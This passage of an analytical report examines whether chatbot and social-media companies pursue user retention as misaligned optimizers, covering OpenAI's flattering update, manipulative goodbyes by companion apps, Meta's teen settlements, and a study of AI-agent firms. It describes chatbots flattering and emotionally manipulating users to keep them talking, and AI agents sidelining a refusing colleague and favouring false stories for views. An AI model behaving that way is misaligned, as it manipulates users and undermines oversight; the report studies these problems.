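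Business Today (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT's growth was 10% after the code red, although that figure can't show that the code red caused the growth. OpenAI missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information reported that it was still approaching one billion in July 2026.

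### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, although it had won its A/B test partly by bringing users back. The company also kept GPT-5 as its default after users complained that the model was cold. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. Fortune (2026) reported that fans of the old model had saved it once before and protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

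These decisions differ a good deal in how much usage they put at risk. By February only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people, so its retirement could hardly affect the company's overall return rate. The break reminders also seem unlikely to reduce it much, since OpenAI's illustration shows a pop-up with two buttons, one labeled "Keep chatting". Making GPT-5 less validating probably put the most usage at risk. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, but it means a company protecting its most troubled users may have to discourage some of its most frequent visitors.

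The data-science blogger varunprajan argues in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* that a company that always chose engagement would never have reversed the April update. In this account, OpenAI tracks some metrics it wants to raise and others, called guardrails, that it doesn't want to damage, and people still decide how much each one counts. That seems right, and it rules out the idea that OpenAI puts retention above everything else. But it doesn't show how much OpenAI would sacrifice for retention. Estimating that would require knowing how many return visits the April version gained and how many GPT-5 lost, and OpenAI has published neither figure.

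The blogger also argues that OpenAI could pursue its October target of 5% more daily users in many hard ways that harm no one, or in one easy way, by making the chatbot more ingratiating again. If OpenAI passed up the easy way while missing its targets, that would be good evidence that its concern for safety constrains its search for users. A friendlier personality that customers select for themselves falls somewhere between the harmless ways and the easy one.

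The outcome that a company's different routes share can suggest its goal. Flattery, a choice of personalities and faster answers could all bring people back. But according to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI also spent 2026 trying to turn ChatGPT from a consumer habit into software that finance, sales and operations teams pay for. That route leads to revenue whether or not ordinary users return. Retention still matters because business customers have to renew their contracts, but a company that replaces one kind of customer with another is more likely to be pursuing revenue than visits.

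### Minutes at Meta

Facebook moved away from time spent as a goal years before OpenAI did. According to Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook's parent company Meta, testified in a deposition that time spent had been one of the company's major engagement goals, but that it had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions", such as comments among friends. Zuckerberg warned that people would spend less time on the site. Weeks later he told investors that changes made late in 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

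Facebook gave up engagement here, but not necessarily retention, since people may tire of strangers' videos sooner than of replies from friends. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which staff worried that comments and shares had declined during 2017 and hoped the new ranking would reverse this. Facebook's own researchers later warned that the ranking rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments. If the Journal's account is right, Facebook replaced a metric that was easy to raise with one that it thought would help the site survive.

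At trials in 2026, lawyers suing Meta produced documents suggesting that the time users spent still mattered at Instagram, which Meta also owns. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that an internal email from 2016 gave the app's overall goal as "teen time spent". Zuckerberg had told Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. But according to the Daily Journal, jurors in Los Angeles saw later "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable.

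A milestone could be a forecast, since a company that thinks its product is improving will expect more use. But if use fell short one year and managers moved engineers or changed the feed to make up the missing minutes, the milestone was working as a goal, whatever Meta called it. The interest in minutes continued after Instagram's founders, who ran the app when that email circulated, left in 2018, though Zuckerberg ran the parent company throughout.

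Bringing people in young is another way to keep them. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes a document from the Los Angeles trial indicating that people who joined Facebook at 11 were four times as likely to keep coming back as older users. According to a 2018 document, to win with teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The ranking change came the same year, but nothing public connects the two, so the interest in younger children can't count as a response to the lost minutes.

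In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Meta has appealed and says that nobody can trace teenagers' mental health to a single app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how young people use its platforms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear two teenagers' claims against Meta and Snap, but by October 30 Meta had settled with both, which was expected to leave Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

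A negligence verdict establishes that a company failed to take reasonable care, not that it aimed at compulsive use. A jury could reach the same verdict about a company that had never measured whether users came back. The internal documents are better evidence of a company's goals than the damages are.

### A limit on teenagers' time

Meta's largest settlement closes a route much more firmly than the ranking change did. On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to new rules for users under 18 in nearly every state. Meta (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. Teenagers need a parent's permission to lift the daily limit. Meta will also pay up to about $18 billion over ten years. Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*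 that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Here a company accepted less use and a very large bill to end the states' lawsuits. But if Instagram's planners expected 46 minutes a day from the average user, a two-hour limit will affect only the heaviest users, who are probably more common among teenagers than adults.

The agreement also leaves other routes to retention open. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalized recommendations, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), but it won't be the default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, said in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) that the company still needs to address the effect of those recommendations.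 He compared the time limit to allowing children only two hours of cigarettes a day.

Meta has six months from the judgment to make the product changes (PPC Land, 2026), so the results won't be visible before 2027. If Meta wants teenagers' attention, we would expect it to put more effort into messaging or into making the permitted two hours more absorbing. It might also encourage parents to lift the limit.

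A rise in messages wouldn't by itself show this, because teenagers who can't scroll may message each other more without any encouragement. Florida isn't on Meta's list of participating states, so if Meta leaves the old rules in place there, Florida's teenagers could serve as a comparison group. Suppose messages per teenager rise by 12% in the participating states and 4% in Florida. The limit would then account for about eight percentage points, but that increase could still have happened without Meta's encouragement. An outsider would also need to know whether Meta had moved engineers to the messaging team or given it a new target after August. The settlement provides for an independent auditor, who may be able to find out.

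### Companion apps and the goodbye

Chai Research found in 2023 that it could raise retention without making conversations much longer. Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models to choose among the chatbot's draft replies, each by predicting something different. They tested each model on a separate group of at least 10,000 new users, followed them for 30 days, and compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

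| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Choosing replies that people didn't ask to replace barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. The margins of error are wide, so the true difference may be smaller. If a regulator had capped the length of conversations, Chai would still have had another way to raise retention. In a later experiment, Irvine and colleagues trained their reward models on the combined signal, which is what one would expect if the company wanted retention and not just long chats.

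Chai also passed up some engagement. Conversations became 6.9% longer when the chatbot drafted eight replies instead of four, and 13.6% longer when it drafted sixteen. But each doubling also doubled the computing cost and risked slowing the replies, so Chai stayed with four.

When a user says goodbye to a companion app, its reply is a small test of whether it will try another way to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examined these replies in six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers coded them for manipulation.

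Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras. So companion chatbots can avoid manipulation. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five despite its history of training on engagement, but its models may have changed a great deal in two years.

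De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The other four tactics averaged between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. Curiosity and anger accounted for some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment didn't. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

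These results concern a few more minutes of conversation, so a different experiment is more relevant to retention. In it, 1,137 adults read one exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the chatbot pretended to grab the user by the arm, 70 when it said it existed only for the user, and 60 when it demanded an answer. After the hook about one more thing, the average was 43, which is not significantly different from the neutral score.

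A company that wanted users to return would therefore use hooks and avoid clinging. The apps did nearly the reverse. About half of the tactics the coders identified were of the three kinds that made people want to quit, and only about a seventh were hooks. This fits a model that has learned to prolong the current conversation, or to play a possessive character, better than it fits a company steering toward retention. The inference isn't secure, because people who imagine using an app may dislike what its real users enjoy, and users themselves wrote many of the characters on Character.ai. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior came from training, from the developers' instructions or from something nobody planned.

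How the companies respond to the findings could settle part of this question. A company that wants retention would remove the clinging farewells but keep the hooks, while one that wants to let people leave would remove both.

### Managers, competition or the company

Even a clear case of persistence could have a simpler explanation than a company with a goal. Managers whose pay or promotion depends on usage will look for a new way to raise it whenever they lose an old one. Turley was already interested in usage metrics when he came to OpenAI. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that hiring an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count how often people used ChatGPT was controversial, because OpenAI researchers asked why usage mattered. OpenAI later bought the firm, which made the metric less dependent on one manager's preferences, but Turley was still in charge when OpenAI set its October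 target.

Competition can make retention tactics more common even if no company is looking for them. If companies that lose their users go out of business, the survivors will be good at keeping them. Suppose two companion apps have 10 million users each, and one pleads with users to stay at 60% of goodbyes while the other does so at 20%. The average across all users is 40%. If 2 million people move to the app that pleads more, the average rises to 44%, although neither company has changed anything. A rise in pleading across an industry therefore doesn't show that any company in it is pursuing retention.

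However, selection among companies is usually slow. OpenAI went from a cooler model in August 2025 to a choice of friendlier personalities in October without any company having to fail. Competition may also explain why surviving companies want retention, much as evolution explains why animals want food. That would explain where the goal came from, which is compatible with the claim that the company has it.

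The explanations make different predictions:

| What happens | If managers follow their own incentives | If competition removes companies that don't retain users | If the company is an agent that wants retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company loses a route and its rivals keep it | Managers paid for usage look for another | The company shrinks and its rivals grow | Whichever department can find another route takes it |
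| Pay stops depending on usage, but revenue still does | The search stops | Little changes until the company loses ground | The company restores the incentive or continues the search without it |
| A department can raise retention only by missing its own target | It refuses | No clear prediction | It agrees, or the company changes its target |

OpenAI's code reds are relevant to the last row. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that the company's leaders had declared several, each time telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Teams that set their own projects aside for ChatGPT were not simply following their own targets. But they were following Altman, the chief executive, so the episode doesn't show whether the goal was the company's or his.

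Dissent among employees is weak evidence about whether a company acts as an agent or its managers follow their own incentives, because objections would be overridden in both cases. OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to the April update. MLex (2026) reported that in an internal chat from 2023, members of Instagram's teen well-being group appeared upset that Meta's lawyers had cut a line about teenagers and parents being worried about social media. An outsider would learn more from a case where no individual manager gained anything by overriding the objections.

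Meta's settlement may test the role of competition. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another", and it has called on YouTube and TikTok to accept the same rules. If both adopt similar limits and make matching payments, Meta's own daily limit falls from two hours to one, and it has to pay the remaining $5.3 billion. Meta is therefore publicly asking for a change that would require it to pay more and reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps. It may care more about losing teenagers to rivals than about those losses, or it may expect the rivals to refuse. If they accept, teenagers will have fewer other apps to move to, and a company that pursued their attention only out of fear of its rivals would have less reason to look for ways around the limit. If Meta kept looking anyway, that would suggest it wants the attention for its own sake.

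None of these observations would show that the model is part of the agent. At OpenAI and Meta, people changed the product, and the released model did nothing to find a new route by itself. A companion app would be the easiest place to look for evidence that the model is involved. Suppose its model replaces forbidden pleas with hooks, as in the earlier test for a separate goal. In the same weeks the product team, which hasn't read the conversations, adds an evening reminder to make up for the lost visits. If each then did less when the other succeeded, we could predict the behavior of both better by treating them as a single agent that wants its users back than by treating them as two separate agents.

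## The argument that corporations are already misaligned optimizers

Many researchers worry that a future AI system will pursue a goal that conflicts with people's interests, and will be too capable for anyone to stop. A company that keeps finding ways to bring users back, whether or not coming back is good for them, looks like a small example of the same problem. Some writers think large corporations have been misaligned optimizers for a long time. Their argument runs:

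1. Large companies are goal-directed.
2. Their goal is profit, or some measure that stands in for profit, and pursuing it conflicts with the interests of many people they affect.
3. They are more capable than any individual.

If so, misaligned optimizers with superhuman abilities already exist. The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same system. It wouldn't follow if a company's launch procedure had one clear goal but only the company as a whole had superhuman abilities.

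### From artificial creatures to slow AIs

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, applied a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent to companies. The definition covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, added that a corporation keeps its knowledge in databases and in its employees' heads, and draws conclusions through its business processes. He pointed out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The firing shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but Apple might still have been nothing more than the managers who removed him. Kuipers accepts that the firing came out of office politics, but he thinks the politics was also how Apple reached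 its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does.

Kuipers explains corporate goals by selection. Companies that fail to accumulate wealth die or get bought, so the survivors are good at accumulating it. As with the moth's wings, this alone doesn't show that they aim to do so. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but he feared that corporations would come to keep people as farmers keep dairy cows. He believed that people could still prevent this.

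Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* made the link to AI risk a year later. It discusses a scenario in which people press a button whenever an AI answers correctly, and the AI works out that it can get more presses by killing everyone and automating the button. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has a similar, though much milder, incentive to get high ratings without giving good answers.

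The idea reached a wide audience through the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk in December 2017. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) compares them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them. Carmakers, brewers and insurers have different goals, but they all pursue revenue because they need it to survive. Companies also outlast the people in them because they can replace any employee, even the chief executive. In a later talk, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Stross described Boeing as having no mind but working like an improvised, rule-based AI system.

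Years before ChatGPT existed, Stross was concerned with how Facebook and mobile games retain users. He observed that a week has only 168 hours, so companies that depend on advertising have to compete for people's attention, and they do it by learning what each person responds to. He expected machine learning to make apps more addictive than A/B testing could.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell blames the way people set goals. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the usual approach to AI as giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it work out the rest. People can rarely write down everything they care about, so a more capable machine does more damage when it pursues the objective they gave it. In a Financial Times column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Russell called the fossil fuel industry "a machine that has human components", set up to maximize profit, and said that it had outwitted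 the rest of the human race. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of his BBC lectures, he thinks it is silly to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, accepts less of the argument. He thinks corporations are more or less agents, and that they have general intelligence because they consist of people, but that they are superhuman only at some tasks. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that companies don't use AI. A chatbot company does, which affects what it can do and who inside it can refuse.

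### A warning, a reassurance and an accusation

People who accept the argument draw very different conclusions from it, and some take it as a warning about AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) observes that Facebook is made up of people who know that others enjoy meaningful offline relationships, yet the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. One such case is enough to refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will care about what people value, but it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to be indifferent.

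Others find the argument reassuring. An early post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, argued that organizations count as intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and because they have great power to get what they want. The world has lived with such organizations for centuries. The research group AI Impacts similarly objected that the case for AI catastrophe "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". Since corporations haven't destroyed the world, anyone who expects AI to do so has to name a relevant difference between AI and corporations.

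A third group uses the argument to accuse companies. In 2017, the writer Ted Chiang argued that machines without remorse or insight already exist and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*). Boing Boing (2017) endorsed the view, which it also attributed to Stross, that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers.

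Slate Star Codex replied that a resemblance can't show that AI is safe. Stars resemble fusion power plants because both run on fusion, but nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. Some commenters answered that Chiang was criticizing capitalism, not assessing AI. That may be a fairer reading of his essay, but on that reading the essay no longer argues that companies are the *real* danger. That claim needs a separate reason to think that AI is less dangerous. It is also odd to treat the two as competing dangers when companies are building the AI.

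Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar complaint about both the reassurance and the accusation. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he calls the reassurance a fallacy of the form "precedented therefore harmless". A candle and a forest fire are both fires, but years of using candles safely are little evidence about the danger of a forest fire. Whether companies are a useful precedent depends on what has kept them from doing more harm and whether the same restraints will apply to AI systems.

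### Three executives and a return rate

It is hard to say what a company's goal is, which complicates the claim that companies are goal-directed. Stross himself says that companies have several agendas, including their official purpose, profit, expansion, and whatever the person currently in charge wants. Yudkowsky adds that an executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of being sued personally, and that companies sometimes behave as if their executives were lazy.

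A system that maximizes something must at least have consistent preferences. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Companies can break this rule even when everyone in them obeys it. Suppose three executives rank three versions of a chatbot:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of growth | Flattering | Candid | Brief |
| Head of safety | Candid | Brief | Flattering |
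| Head of finance | Brief | Flattering | Candid |

Two of the three reviewers prefer the flattering version to the candid one, two prefer the candid version to the brief one, and two prefer the brief version to the flattering one. Whichever version the company releases, a majority would vote to replace it with another, so no goal can explain all of the committee's votes. This is related to the discursive dilemma, in which consistent reviewers produce an inconsistent committee.

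A launch rule based on return rates ends the cycle because it ranks the versions by a single number. If 42% of users return to the flattering version, 41% to the candid one and 39% to the brief one, the company releases the flattering one no matter how its executives would have voted. (With small samples, chance could still produce a cycle among three separate tests.) The company then has one consistent goal for every decision the rule covers. Profit rarely works this neatly, because a launch's effect on profit may take years to appear and executives can argue about the forecast, whereas a weekly return rate is available after a week. Retention is therefore an unusually favorable case for the argument.

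But the rule covers very little. Slingshot's loop had a very clear goal but could only choose between prompts, while a company has many other ways to act. A company could combine a clear goal with that wider range of actions by giving every department the same metric, so that pay, hiring and advertising all depend on it. Even then, the finance department would presumably notice if the company was retaining users at a loss.

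The argument may not need corporations to be perfectly consistent, since people have conflicting desires and still do plenty of harm. Stross admits that the car industry isn't a pure maximizer, but thinks it starts to resemble one when combined with the oil, road-building and insurance industries. He puts road deaths at about one and a quarter million a year. These deaths are a terrible side effect, but they are a poor example of what an optimizer does, because insurers would like fewer crashes and oil companies hardly care how many there are. If industries that don't share a goal can cause this much harm, finding a single agent behind a harm matters less than the argument suggests.

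### What profit has to do with people's interests

Many people believe the law requires companies to maximize profit, which would make conflict with everyone else's interests very hard to avoid. Kuipers traces the belief to *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 case in which Michigan's supreme court held that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. A Delaware court seemed to confirm this in 2010, when it found that Craigslist's directors had failed in their duty to eBay, a shareholder, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of its value.

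But American courts usually presume that directors are acting in the company's interest, and whoever sues them must show otherwise. In *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case, Delaware's supreme court allowed a board to consider customers, employees and the community when responding to a bid. The next year, in *Revlon*, the court held that the board must get the highest price for shareholders once a sale is inevitable. Kuipers concludes that a company that isn't up for sale may consider other people's interests if it can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. The directors of a chatbot company could therefore approve a candid version that loses a point of retention, and it would be hard to disprove their explanation that users' trust will benefit shareholders later.

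Even without a legal duty, companies need money. Stross aptly compares their need for revenue to mammals' need to breathe, though needing something doesn't imply maximizing it. A company with large profits can afford to give some up, while one that is about to run out of cash has fewer options. The pressure to put profit first therefore depends on a company's finances and competitors, so a struggling companion app company is a better example of a profit maximizer than an established firm with money to spare.

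Profit is also partly a measure of how much good a company does its customers. In Adam Smith's classic "invisible hand" argument, businesses that want customers' money have to offer something customers want, and competition forces them to offer more of it for less. Kuipers doesn't think this is enough to make a corporation a good member of society. The invisible hand works best when customers can judge what they are buying and nobody else is harmed, but the fossil fuel industry does serious harm to people other than its customers.

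Laws can correct some of this misalignment. Stross credits regulation for much of the improvement in cars, which once came without seat belts or crumple zones. He also describes two ways regulation fails. Regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and may go on serving their former colleagues. Laws can also arrive too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, when websites could already track people without cookies. Regulators have even less time to respond to a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

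Retention is hard to interpret because customers may not be able to judge what they are getting. A person may return to a chatbot because it helps, or because they feel unable to stop. Suppose a company tests two versions on 1,000 people each. Of the 420 people who return to the first version, 380 find it useful and 40 feel unable to stop. Of the 410 who return to the second, 400 find it useful and 10 feel unable to stop. If the company chooses by return rate, it will launch the first version, although that version helps fewer people and four times as many feel unable to stop using it.

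OpenAI treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That is true for most of the people in this example, but it still leads to the wrong choice. The company could roughly estimate how many regular users return for other reasons by offering them an easy way to block the app for a week and counting how many accept, since someone who returns because a product is useful has little reason to lock themselves out of it.

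The source of the company's revenue matters too. If advertisers pay for each visit, a compulsive visit earns as much as a helpful one. If users pay a flat monthly fee, extra visits use computing power without adding revenue, and the company mainly needs users to think the service is worth renewing. A subscription therefore removes the reason to fill users' every spare hour, though the conflict remains because a dependent user may well renew. Stross blamed "smartphone addiction" on advertising in particular.

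Russell's proposed remedy for AI would also help here. He wants machines to be uncertain about human preferences and to learn about them from what people do and say. In his mathematical models, a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off, because the person may know something the robot doesn't. A company could likewise treat its return rate as evidence that a version might be good for people, which a psychiatrist's objection or many complaints could outweigh. If the Times is right about April 2025, OpenAI's managers treated it more like the objective. A company can decide to use the number differently without giving up on profit.

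### Where a company beats its best employee

A company outperforms an individual most on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. Yudkowsky calls companies strongly superhuman at this sort of task.

His contrasting example is the board game Go. Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, when the best human players could still beat any computer. It could have found its strongest player and let that person choose the moves. Thousands of colleagues would have added very little, and the company would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players discussed their moves online and voted on them.

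In Miles's simple model of why extra people help so little, everyone on a team suggests a strategy and the team uses the best one. If the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of 10 suggestions will score about 131 on average, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. The last 900 people add only 15 points. Real teams do worse because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and someone has to recognize which idea is best. Miles concludes that a company can't use a strategy that is too clever for its decision-makers to appreciate.

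An A/B test partly removes that limit. Nobody has to recognize a good way of retaining users if the company can try several and count who comes back. OpenAI didn't need to know why HH brought users back to choose it. A company that tests thousands of changes can therefore accumulate methods of keeping users that no employee would have picked or could explain. Someone or something still has to propose each change, and the test can't detect consequences that appear after it ends.

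Yudkowsky next asks whether an outsider can do better than the company. He calls a system epistemically efficient if nobody can reliably spot errors in its predictions, and instrumentally efficient if nobody can see a better way for it to reach its goals. Stock prices come close to epistemic efficiency, but the companies themselves don't. When a company announces a foolish plan, its share price often falls immediately, which means investors saw the mistake before the company did. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on how projects will turn out. Yudkowsky suspects the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

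Companies do even worse at strategy, where no known method combines many people's judgment into something better than the best individual's. Yudkowsky thinks they are usually less astute than their smartest employee, and often seem less astute than their chief executive. Chatbot companies have made such mistakes even about retention, as with the clinging messages that companion apps send when users say goodbye. Anyone who had seen De Freitas and colleagues' survey results could have told them to drop these messages. An optimizer that an outsider can correct so easily is much less frightening than one whose mistakes no outsider could find.

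Companies also don't reason or react faster than individuals. A thousand employees can read a thousand complaints in the time it takes one person to read one, but they can't finish a chain of reasoning any faster when each step depends on the one before. In Miles's terms, a company can have superhuman throughput (the amount of work it completes in a week) without superhuman latency (the time it takes to react). He thinks slow reactions are a large part of why governments can control companies at all. OpenAI took days to withdraw the April update, and that was quick for a large organization.

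A company can't measure retention faster by adding engineers or computers. To find out how many people come back next week, it has to wait until next week. It can run more tests at once, but to get an answer sooner it has to rely on a prediction.

All of this assumes, as Miles does, that the company consists only of people. A chatbot company also has a model that answers millions of users at once, within seconds, and the company can change how it says goodbye to all of them by tomorrow. No company could retrain a million human salespeople overnight. The model doesn't help much with tasks that resemble Go, such as deciding how to respond to a lawsuit, if executives still make those decisions themselves. But at the narrow task of keeping people talking, the company and its model together have both a clear goal and abilities that no individual has, a combination that the argument requires and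 most companies lack. This makes the composite system a misaligned optimizer in the report's sense, at least where retention conflicts with users' interests, though it is still far from a superintelligence.

### People who can refuse

Yudkowsky argues that even if companies have misaligned goals and some superhuman abilities, they haven't done more damage because they consist of people and are surrounded by equals.

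Companies hardly ever pursue a goal against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders. Even the people in a tobacco company would object to being turned into paperclips, although Yudkowsky can imagine a board of directors maneuvering itself into pressing a button that did this to everyone, including the directors. Companies also have to deal with other companies of the same size, governments and the public, all of whom think at least as fast as they do. Much of the pressure falls on individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the profits would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would risk prison.

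A paperclip maximizer would have no employees who could refuse to go along with it. It could copy itself instead of hiring, and every copy would have the same goal. Yudkowsky also thinks it might improve its own thinking so quickly that a two-month lead over the next AI project would be decisive, leaving it with no equals. This is more speculative, and if several AI systems advanced at about the same pace, each would have rivals, as companies do. But they would still have no human employees, and that is enough to undermine the reassuring use of the argument, because the good behavior of organizations made of people is weak evidence about how organizations without them would behave.

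Employees are less likely to stop a company from pursuing user retention than from committing murder. Someone who would never help to kill anyone may be willing to release a slightly more flattering chatbot, because the harm is uncertain, it falls on strangers, and most users will be fine. Employees who do have concerns may object without refusing to do the work. An objection can change a manager's mind, but the manager doesn't have to find someone else to do the work unless they refuse. According to the Times, OpenAI employees objected before the April update, but the company released it anyway.

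Kuipers's comparison with dairy cows fits a company that optimizes only for retention better than stories about human extinction do. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, such a company would have a reason to keep its users alive, but it would have no reason to keep them happy or to give them other ways to spend their time.

### When models do the staff's work

Kuipers imagined a corporation with no people in it, not even shareholders. He thought companies could plausibly come to work toward this if they saw employees only as a cost. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues described how a whole society might drift in that direction, which they called gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people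 satisfied, and people lose their influence without any single system seizing power.

Staff might lose influence well before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine humans and AI. Those teams may win by working faster or better, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully. A chatbot company could keep its whole safety team, with as many people formally able to refuse as before, but have each member approve whatever an assistant recommends.

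Replacing employees with copies of a single model can also make it less likely that anyone refuses to go along with a harmful release. Suppose the release has to pass through ten employees, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company replaces eight of them with copies of a model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, but whose copies all decide alike, only three independent decisions remain, and the chance of a refusal falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

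Automation could also strengthen the restraint. If the model had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would rise to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95², or about 55%. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model doesn't risk losing its income by refusing. But much depends on who trains it. A chatbot company that reviews its releases with its own model decides through training what the reviewer will object to, which no employer can do with human staff.

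In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal stops anything when the whole staff consists of AI models. The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, built an imaginary consulting firm in which AI agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. They gave the firm ten assignments based on real cases in which American regulators had penalized companies. One asked for ways to increase a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. They gave the same assignments to a single agent running on the same model, then scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its models.

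The firms wrote better but less ethical business proposals than the single agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, proposals by single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics, partly because single agents refused the assignment more often. When an agent inside a firm refused, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. But the difference in refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among proposals that addressed the assignment, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher. In an assignment about social media growth, the closest of the ten to retention, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and firms averaged 3.41.

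Shen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the division of labor. An agent that works on one small part of a problem tends to overlook ethical concerns about the whole, and agents that do notice them fail to correct the others. Asking agents to review the work didn't close the gap. In another task, a team of agents had to build software that recommended news articles and maximized views. The researchers had arranged for false stories to attract more views on average, so a team could get more views by recommending them. Chatbot companies have a similar incentive to let their models flatter users if flattery brings them back.

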